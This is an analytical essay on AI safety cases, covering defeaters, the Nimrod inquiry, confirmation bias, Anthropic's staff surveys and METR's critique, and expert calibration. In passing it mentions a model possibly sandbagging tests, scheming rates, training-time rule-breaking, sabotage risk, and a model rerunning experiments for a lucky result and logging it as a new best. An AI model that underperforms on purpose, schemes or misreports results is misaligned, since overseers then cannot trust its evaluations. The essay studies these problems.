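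Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true minus its probability if the claim is false, divided by the sum of the two. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Heron would almost certainly fail the one-hour tests (0.99) if it could not break into real networks, but would probably fail them (0.9) even if it could do so overnight. The measure is then about 0.05, so the tests give almost no support for the claim. If a capable Heron would fail overnight tests with a probability of only 0.1, the measure for those tests is about 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high, which can still expose a bad test. They point out that "passed N tests" is weak evidence of reliability, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests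 if nobody counts the failures along the way.

Their most demanding requirement is the indefeasibility criterion. The people who write a safety case must deal with every doubt they have identified, and must be sure that "no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion". Every case has some residual doubts, but it can still meet the criterion if people have examined each one and consciously decided to accept it. The case fails if there may be important doubts that nobody has found, or known doubts that nobody has decided whether to accept.

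Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team look for doubts the safety case has missed by writing a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team has the easier job, since one strong defeater is enough. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby still regarded countercases as an idea to evaluate.

Someone must also be able to check the decision to dismiss a doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for raising or dismissing each defeater, how serious it is and what assumptions were made. If Heron's developer dismisses the overnight problem because no customer has yet run a session longer than an hour, a later reviewer can see from the record that the problem should be reopened once a customer does.

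### Where judgement enters

A careful structure makes the judgements in a safety case easier to find, but people still have to make them. The sub-claim about attackers rests on a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm and how. The security staff may be wrong that an unskilled attacker needs Heron to do everything. Someone who has bought a stolen password might need help with only one step, in which case Heron's failure to do the whole job is weak evidence for the sub-claim. Experts can disagree about such premises even after a developer has published them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by outside reviewers, argues that a model could cause severe harm without exceptional stealth.

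Using practice networks as a proxy for real ones requires another judgement. Real networks may be harder to attack because they have alert defenders, or easier because they have forgotten old machines. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the step from evidence to claim as a record of a human assessment that the evidence is persuasive. Better tests can inform that assessment, but somebody still has to decide whether the tests are realistic enough.

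Judging whether a list of hazards is complete is harder still, because the missing items are ones that nobody thought of. The small case for Heron considers only unskilled attackers and leaves out, for example, the possibility that Heron deletes a customer's data by mistake. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Even a complete list can go out of date when a customer connects the model to a new tool. In their own worked example, Bloomfield and Rushby listed two sources of doubt about a statistical model, then added a third entry for "other doubts" because they were not sure the list was complete.

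Finally, somebody must decide that the remaining doubt is small enough. A developer can put a number on that doubt, but the number also depends on judgement. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for sufficient evidence, presumably because it depends on how much harm the system could do. British safety law offers the rule of thumb that a risk should be reduced until the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but someone must still weigh the effort against the benefit. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing hidden goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Whether 1% is small enough depends on what the model would do in those cases and how many people use it.

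### The Nimrod and its safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling, collected in a bay in the lower fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression. The duct dated from about 1969, and the manufacturer had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

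The Nimrod's safety case should have exposed the danger. British regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, did most of the work, a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

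Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led that inquiry, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". His *Nimrod Review* (2009) describes how each organisation let the others down. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The fire hazard from the duct, listed as H73, was both open and unclassified. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and marked H73 "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader later told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the bay as improbable and should have graded it higher.

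Haddon-Cave found that behind these failures was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people involved assumed what the safety case was supposed to show, and treated it as paperwork. To someone who already believes an aircraft is safe, an open hazard looks like an unfinished form, and closing it with a mild grade seems reasonable. The engineers and aircrew at the Nimrods' home base might have objected, but they had no part in the work, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

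This error was avoidable. The fatal hazard was on the list, and in November 2004 a duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have served as a warning. The case also passed through three organisations, but each relied on work it had not checked, so their approvals added little protection. An AI developer with several layers of review could have the same problem.

Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he called safety cases invaluable when used properly, but said that many had become self-fulfilling prophecies. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, keep them short and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety.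 According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry rejected risk cases, but British regulators do warn about the pitfalls of the Nimrod safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on them, and the nuclear regulator, ONR, covers them in an appendix to its own guide.

### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Haddon-Cave blamed a badly made safety case and wanted to keep safety cases as a method. Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, overstated this finding in her slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, where she wrote that the investigation had placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases.

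Leveson's main objection, which does not depend on the Nimrod, is that people can always construct an argument that a system is safe, and find evidence for it, whether or not it is safe. Because of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes, a team whose goal is to prove safety will notice the evidence of safety. Her alternative is to model how a system's parts and operators control one another, and then look for ways in which that control could fail. She reports that analysts using this method found so many routes to an accidental launch in an American missile-defence system that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of those routes, every component was working as its designers intended.

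In *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list discussion of a newspaper article on chemical accidents, safety engineers disputed whether prescribing the process would avoid the bias. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, argued that every regulatory system is open to the bias because a developer always presents its own evidence. A company can hold the required review and file beautiful paperwork even if the review was useless. Leveson answered that a company following a prescribed process cannot choose what the regulator sees. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin wrote that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that he saw no systematic bias among the assessors he knew.

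A company that must report 40 named tests cannot quietly drop the five that went badly, so prescribing tests removes one opportunity for bias. It does not ensure that the company ran the tests well, or that they were the right tests. Prescribing the wrong tests is an especially serious problem for AI developers, whose tests become outdated within months. A rule that developers must report every relevant test they ran, including the failures, would keep some of the benefit without fixing the list in advance.

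Accident statistics do not settle the dispute over safety cases. Leveson pointed out that SUBSAFE, the American submarine safety programme, has an excellent record without them. But in the same discussion she warned against attributing differences in accident rates to a style of regulation, noting that Britain's good workplace safety record began at least a century before safety cases. That warning applies to SUBSAFE too. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) were still asking which research methods could show whether safety cases work.

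Some practitioners have accepted much of the criticism. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Hawkins tries to reduce the bias by changing how people write the case. After writing each level of the argument, they look for challenges and deal with them before starting the next. For an insulin pump, they would begin with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use and divide it into claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. They would then look for flaws in that division before collecting evidence for any of the claims, and repeat the exercise whenever the pump or its use changed. This seems better than leaving criticism to a final review, when the design is finished and objections are harder to act on.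 But the pump example only illustrates the method and does not show that teams using it make fewer mistakes.

### The neglect of development

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety researchers for using the term "safety case" without adopting the most important practice from older industries, where engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. In the AI literature, they argue, a model counts as safe to deploy because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They contrast this with an aircraft engine, which is safe because of the decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and for which firing birds at it is only one of many checks.

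An AI developer makes comparable decisions, such as whether to remove material on weapons from the training data or to reject a design that would hide the model's reasoning from its overseers. Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to cover these decisions, and they sketch one that divides the argument for each hazard into parts on development, deployment and what happens afterwards.

The criticism is mostly fair as a description of the literature. Feakins and colleagues quote Clymer and colleagues, who focus on deployment decisions but say that a developer could adapt their framework to decide whether to continue training. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system, and that Hilton and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed a separate safety case for the first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object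 that separate cases split up decisions that affect one another. Company practice has since moved a little in their direction, as OpenAI has added reviews before internal use. But a developer can hold more reviews and still consider only how the model behaved in the latest tests.

The comparison with engines is weak because an engineer can calculate fairly well how a thicker fan blade will behave, but nobody can calculate what a model will do from a description of its training. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the older industries' quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. Evidence from development therefore cannot replace tests of the finished model.

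Evidence about training can, however, change how convincing those tests are. Heron's 20 failures on the practice networks would be unsurprising and fairly convincing if its developer had kept hacking exercises out of its training. If the developer had trained Heron on thousands of them, the same failures would be suspicious, and a sensible reviewer would ask whether the test was broken or the model was holding back. Claude Mythos Preview is a real example. A safety case that included the rule-breaking Anthropic had seen during training would have given the reviewers in the 24-hour review a specific reason to test the long working sessions in which the worst behaviour later appeared.

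## Safety cases that rest on staff surveys and expert impressions

Once a model passes the tests its developer expected it to fail, the developer needs other evidence to claim that the model cannot do something dangerous. It can ask people who know the relevant work whether the model could do it. Anthropic began to rely on such answers in November 2025, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.5 could do the job of an AI researcher.

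Anthropic worries that models able to do AI research could speed up AI progress until the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk no longer work. The policy it followed until February 2026 therefore set a capability threshold, called AI R&D-4, which a model crossed if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely at Anthropic. Anthropic stressed that a model could do most of that researcher's short tasks and still fall below the threshold.

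### How the tests ran out

Anthropic had set pass marks for its tests that any model able to do the whole job ought to reach, so a model that fell short could not have crossed the threshold. In one test, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs an AI model's basic calculations. Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. Opus 4.5 achieved a 252-fold speedup. Three months later, Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with an experimental scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work), but only 190-fold with the standard one. On a broader set of research tasks with a pass mark of 0.6, the two models scored 0.604 and 0.612.

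Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. The tests are short, well-defined tasks that a computer can grade, but a junior researcher also has to spend weeks on a vague problem, ask colleagues for help and decide what to drop. Anthropic expected Opus 4.5 to do badly at this kind of work, but had no test for it. Opus 4.6 did fail one test, which was to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. It got 66% of the complex cases right, and the pass mark was 90%. But a single failure is weak evidence for ruling out that the model could do a junior researcher's job, since many entry-level researchers might fail the same test.

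Anthropic could have written longer tests, but it suspected that building a representative set of tasks would take more resources and work less well than studying how the model affected the company's staff.

### The first survey and its majority rule

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, most of them from among the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. They each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, took notes and estimated how much it raised their productivity. Anthropic then asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher. It would judge the model to be below the threshold if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. Nobody said yes, and the median estimate was a doubling. Two people called the model a near-complete replacement for an entry-level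 researcher, with significant caveats.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to the rule. He argued that if a quarter of the staff thought a model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could, yet the model would still pass. Greenblatt still thought that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but he relied on evidence from outside the system card, such as METR's measurements, and on an assumption that the model was not a big leap from its predecessors. With the system card alone, he would have been much less sure.

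Greenblatt seems right to object to the majority rule. A majority vote suits questions on which every voter has much the same evidence, but Anthropic's researchers do different jobs, and the few who say yes may be the ones who have seen the model do their work. Greenblatt wanted a lower threshold for yes answers, at least a week or two of access to the model before anyone answered, and publication of the exact questions.

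### Sixteen answers about Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff about Opus 4.6. It included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because the heaviest users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. It admitted, though, that people who use a model less find it harder to judge.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6, given three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools, would probably become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

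Several of these last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. For example, someone might rate the model as a replacement for a researcher but doubt that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 of 16.

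Anthropic had not set a limit on yes answers in advance. It expected only that a model past the threshold would receive many, from most or all parts of the company. Greenblatt's objection therefore applies in a different form. Five of the 16 answers were yes, or 31%, which is more than the quarter he would have found worrying, so whether the survey was reassuring depended entirely on the follow-up conversations.

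The written comments are more useful than the count because they describe weaknesses that others could check. Respondents said Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job and sometimes finished a week's work in under a day with some guidance. But it lost track of large codebases, missed the consequences of its changes where no test covered them, and struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new. Anthropic called its conclusion that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought a model would very probably cross it soon.

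The survey reappeared in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the survey that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but did not repeat that five had first answered otherwise.

### METR's review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how much the survey could support. METR obtained the survey questions and a description of the follow-ups under a non-disclosure agreement.

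The lowest answer to the main question on Anthropic's survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at 1%. A company needs to know which of these its staff believe before it calls a risk very low, and the survey gave them no way to say.

The survey's wording also favoured ruling the threshold out. Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the level of safeguards attached to the threshold, and told respondents at the start that it was a main input on ruling that level in or out. The main question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might lead respondents to understate what the model could do.

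Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. Even if every conversation is fair, this can only lower the reported risk, because people who chose "unlikely" by mistake never get a chance to correct it. METR added that people may feel more pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, and classed the problem as minor. Anthropic had good reason to query contradictory answers, but it could have put the same questions to a few of the other eleven in an afternoon.

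One of the five never directly answered the main question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR (2026) listed this among the significant issues in its original review. Its updated review assumes that Anthropic will correct the sentence. The mistake changes the count by only one, but it also happened to remove the last sign of disagreement from the published result, and Anthropic could have avoided it because it knew the answer was missing.

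METR doubted that even a well-designed survey would have been enough. Its earlier trial with software developers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work. It also pointed out that if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the direction, every researcher could truthfully say that the model had not replaced them, yet progress might still be dangerously fast. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early sign of what models could automate in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an argument for it.

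METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but objected that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the risk report. It agreed because of its own testing of the model and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a whole field of research. Private evidence from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped but was not enough.

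METR says this outside evidence had accumulated since the model's release, so Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer did not have it when they approved the launch. Their decision turned out to be right, but METR found the published evidence for it inadequate. A company that reasons the same way about a more dangerous model cannot count on months of harmless public use to confirm its decision afterwards.

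Most of METR's recommendations would take little effort. Anthropic could add a survey answer such as "<1% chance" or let people write any percentage, use neutral wording, survey more people, and report how long each had used the model. METR also suggested tracking the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and its spending on AI research, which might reveal acceleration earlier.

### Making less depend on the threshold

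Anthropic was open about much of this, and its own system card reported the split of 11, 3 and 2 and the follow-ups. The company also had evidence besides the survey. When it examined how staff used Opus 4.6, it found a significant number of real research tasks that the model had failed and that entry-level researchers would have found straightforward. These failures seem to be stronger evidence than an opinion about the next three months, though Anthropic didn't publish how many there were.

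Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty mainly by arranging to comply with its policy whether or not the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to meet a certain standard of security, which it already did, and to write a case that the model would not cause serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to write such a case, which it called a sabotage risk report, for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

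Anthropic (2025) had already tried the method on an older model, Claude Opus 4, with reviews by its Alignment Stress Testing team and METR. Nothing depended on that result, because Anthropic had ruled out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. But Anthropic wrote the Opus 4.6 report so that compliance would not rest on a difficult and subjective assessment of what the model could do.

This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain threshold, and Anthropic has treated its safeguards against biological weapons similarly, but the method has two limits. First, a sabotage risk report covers harm that the model itself causes, whereas much of the danger of automated research would remain even if the model did exactly what people asked. Second, the next threshold, at which a model dramatically accelerates AI progress, called for much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had not yet worked these out, so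 it could not adopt them early. To argue that Opus 4.6 posed little danger of that kind, it still had to show that the model was not capable enough. The survey therefore became the main evidence again in the February risk report, weeks after Anthropic had found a way to rely on it less.

### Mythos Preview and the judgement of one officer

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, its new policy had changed the threshold to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic still asked staff whether the model could replace entry-level researchers. Of 18 respondents, one thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic did not ask the respondents again this time, possibly because METR had sent it a draft list of objections two weeks earlier. It wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall if it did, as they had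 for Opus 4.6.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Threshold | Automating an entry-level researcher | Automating an entry-level researcher | Two years of AI progress in one |
| Respondents | 18, mostly very heavy users | 16, from a wider range of roles | 18 |
| Limit on worrying answers | Half say yes, or a median gain of 3× | None | None stated |
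| Answers on replacement | None said yes | 5 likely or already possible; Anthropic reported 0 after follow-up | 1 already possible, 4 at 50% |
| Estimated productivity gain | 2× (median) | 2× (median) | About 4× (geometric mean) |

Anthropic changed the respondents, the rule or the threshold each time, so the three sets of answers do not form a trend. In the last row, which may be the most important, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. A gain of that size would probably have prevented a rule-out under the rule used for Opus 4.5.

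Anthropic replied that progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the fourfold gain that staff reported. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, which is a simplification, a fourfold gain would raise it by about 30%. The reasoning is plausible, but it applies an uncertain estimate of how progress depends on productivity to the kind of staff guesses that METR distrusts.

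Anthropic also introduced a measure that started from benchmark scores rather than opinions. It combined the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks into a single index by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. Anthropic then compared how fast its best models had improved before and after a chosen date. Depending on the date, the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, which on its face looks like the doubling that the threshold describes.

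To find out why, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the recent advances, who confirmed that they had made them without significant help from AI. Its interpretation of its most objective measure therefore depended on staff's own accounts of how much they, rather than AI, had contributed. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the advances were secret. It added that the index lags, since any acceleration up to Mythos Preview would be due to earlier models, and the effect of Mythos Preview itself would appear only in its successors. This lag is a fair reason not to be alarmed by the rise, but it also means that a flat index would not have been reassuring.

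Anthropic relied mainly on a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and observed how research was going. The officer concluded that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic conceded that outsiders would find it hard to see the basis for this conclusion, and published some of the model's failures to help them. In one, the model finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one such result as a new best.

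Readers can use such examples to consider whether a competent junior researcher would behave this way, but not to estimate how often the model does. Anthropic chose them partly because they were easy to share.

### Later models

In its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as its most capable model so far but still well below its human engineers at AI research. The company sounded less comfortable in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's products and systems, and that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

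The August risk report also covered Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic uses internally. The company does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By then Anthropic had a numerical score for how well a model could substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2.

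A score like this improves on a yes-or-no survey because readers can see a model approaching the threshold. But if Mythos 5 is the more capable model, the first two figures are in the wrong order, so a difference of a few points may mean little. The larger rise for Model 2 is also hard to interpret, because Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's benchmark index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He guesses that the index understates a model built for internal research rather than general use, in which case the public-facing measure would miss the ability of most concern.

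Someone still has to decide what score is too high. Mowshowitz, who found the July change to the threshold acceptable, no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model hasn't technically crossed a threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far.

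### How this compares with expert judgement in biology

Anthropic also relies on experts to assess the risk of biological weapons. For Opus 4.5, it had just one specialist question the model over two days, with no fixed standard for the result. The specialist thought some of the model's ideas for enhanced biological threats were credible, and Anthropic treated this judgement as an early warning. For Opus 4.6, the company consulted more than a dozen experts.

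For biology, Anthropic also has evidence from controlled trials, which it lacks for AI research. In one trial, it asked PhD-level scientists to write out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with the model's help and some without. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme. People using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have been concerned by an average below 1.8. Anthropic could compare the two groups' work, so it did not have to rely on participants' estimates of how much the model helped them.

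This trial also depends on judgement. Anthropic lowered the limit from 4.5 errors to 1.8 after consulting experts, which makes a model easier to clear, although Opus 4.6 would have passed under either limit. Participants had three days, compared with four in the Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic acknowledged that it understood too little about real attackers to know how trial results translate into danger. Still, experts who disagree with the limit of 1.8 can propose another, which they cannot do with an officer's impression of how research is going.

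Outside testers of Mythos Preview came fairly close to this design. They gave the model a machine-learning problem whose solution was unpublished, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports an estimate that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement what Mythos Preview found. But the problem was unusually suitable for automation because it was well defined and gave quick feedback. A test of the weaknesses that staff keep reporting would need a vaguer problem, several weeks, and experts to mark the result.

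## How much risk a confident judgement can rule out

Suppose the head of safety at Heron's developer tells the chief executive she is 95% confident that the chance of a disaster after release is at most 1 in 10,000. The 5% chance that she is wrong matters far more than the 1 in 10,000, which is the number he will probably remember.

### The doubt swamps the claim

In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out how much more. They were writing about the chance that safety-critical software fails when called on, but their reasoning also works for a release if one treats it as a single occasion that may end in disaster.

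Call the claimed limit y and the doubt x. The head of safety has said only that the chance of disaster is at most y, and that she might be wrong about this with probability x. To find the worst case that fits her statement, assume that the chance is exactly y if she is right, and that disaster is certain if she is wrong. The overall chance is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.0001, this comes to about 1 in 20, which is 500 times the figure she gave. Tightening her claim to 1 in a million with the same confidence would still leave the result at about 1 in 20, while halving her doubt would roughly halve it.

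Someone who wants to treat the overall chance as no more than 1 in 1,000 needs 99.91% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. An overall chance of 1 in 100,000 requires more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues thought real experts were unlikely ever to express such confidence, and said nobody would believe them if they did.

Doubt also matters under milder assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an assessor who thinks a failure rate of 0.003 is most likely but that much higher rates are possible. If she is only about 67% confident that the rate is below 0.01, the average rate implied by her beliefs is 0.01, more than three times the rate she thinks most likely. They also asked 12 experts to judge a real safety system, giving them more information and a chance to confer during the exercise. Three had strong doubts and gave very high failure rates. The rest were about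 90% confident that the system would fail less than once in 100 demands, but their answers implied an average failure rate of about once in 100 demands.

### When the worst case is too pessimistic

Few people believe that disaster is certain if the head of safety is wrong about Heron. Suppose she could show that her limit was at most 100 times too low. The chance of disaster would then be no more than 1 in 100 even if she was wrong, and the overall chance would drop to about 1 in 1,700. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option but warn that such an assumption is harder to defend. For a new model, someone would have to explain why an undiscovered ability could not be more than 100 times as dangerous as expected.

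*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows that a record of safe use also helps. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 uses. Before anyone has used it, the worst-case probability that the next use fails is about 0.05. This falls to 0.0023 after 10 uses without a failure and to 0.0009 after 50, because a system that nearly always failed would have failed by then. But it never falls below the original 1 in 2,000 (0.0005) unless the assessor also gives some probability to the system having no faults.

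AI developers can use only part of this result, because it holds only if the trial uses resemble the real ones and somebody notices every failure. The fifty security firms that try Heron first do not represent the people who would misuse it, and a customer who gets help with a weapon will not report it. Limited release can therefore reveal frequent faults, such as deleting a customer's files in every tenth session, but months of harmless use may not reveal a disaster that requires a rare and skilled attacker.

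Another option is to make less depend on the judgement. Bishop and colleagues describe how British regulators did this in the early 1990s at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The plans required the reactor's protection software to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could back up the software. The regulators accepted that figure, and extensive testing later supported it. An AI developer could likewise rely on a second safeguard, provided that whatever defeats the first would not also defeat the second.

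### Sixteen colleagues are not sixteen witnesses

Asking more people tends to reduce a company's doubt less than it would if their estimates were independent. With 16 independent estimates, many of the errors would cancel, and the variance of the average (a measure of its random error) would be a sixteenth of that of a single estimate. But colleagues tend to make the same errors, because they use the same model for similar work, read the same internal results and hear each other's opinions.

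Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average of n estimates is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single estimate. The group is therefore worth only as much as this number of independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Sixteen colleagues are worth 4 independent people if their correlation ρ is 0.2, and about 1.9 if it is 0.5. Asking more colleagues barely helps, since at ρ = 0.5 even a thousand are worth less than two independent people. Four people from different organisations, with a correlation of 0.05, would be worth about 3.5. A company that wants a better answer should therefore look for people who have seen different evidence before it looks for more people.

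These correlations are illustrative, because it is unclear how anyone would measure ρ for an AI company's staff without knowing the right answers. The formula is for averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no votes. But it explains why unanimity among close colleagues should reassure a chief executive less than it usually does.

Dissent deserves more attention than a vote gives it. Suppose 15 people put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and one person puts it at 1 in 10. Her estimate doesn't change a majority vote, but it raises the simple average to about 6 in 1,000, more than 60 times what the others think. Neither answer is obviously right, because she may know something the others don't or may be mistaken. It makes sense to ask her and a few of the others for their reasons.

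### How well experts know what they know

So far, we have assumed that the head of safety is right 95% of the time when she says she is 95% confident. Whether that is true depends on her calibration, which is how closely her stated confidence matches how often she is right.

Research on calibration has mostly found overconfidence. In a study that Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa began in the 1960s, students gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. About 40% of the answers fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. Feedback roughly halved the error rate, which still left it about ten times too high. Experts can be overconfident too. In 1976, Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven prominent geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance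 of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

Weather forecasters do much better. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. Forecasters make similar predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. People who approve AI models make a few such decisions a year and may never learn how close a harmless launch came to disaster.

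The most relevant evidence for AI developers comes from a randomised trial by METR. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools on that task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

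Outsiders were even further off. METR offered 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts money for accurate predictions of the result. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The two groups made almost the same mistake, as happens when errors are correlated.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They could tell which tasks were long but misjudged how AI changed the time they took, perhaps because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison. A company that asks its staff how much faster a model makes them is asking for the same kind of comparison.

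The slowdown result is out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools and 57 programmers. Those who had taken part before now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were also compatible with a small slowdown. The true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers admitted holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% time saving on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The programmers therefore seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would speed up.

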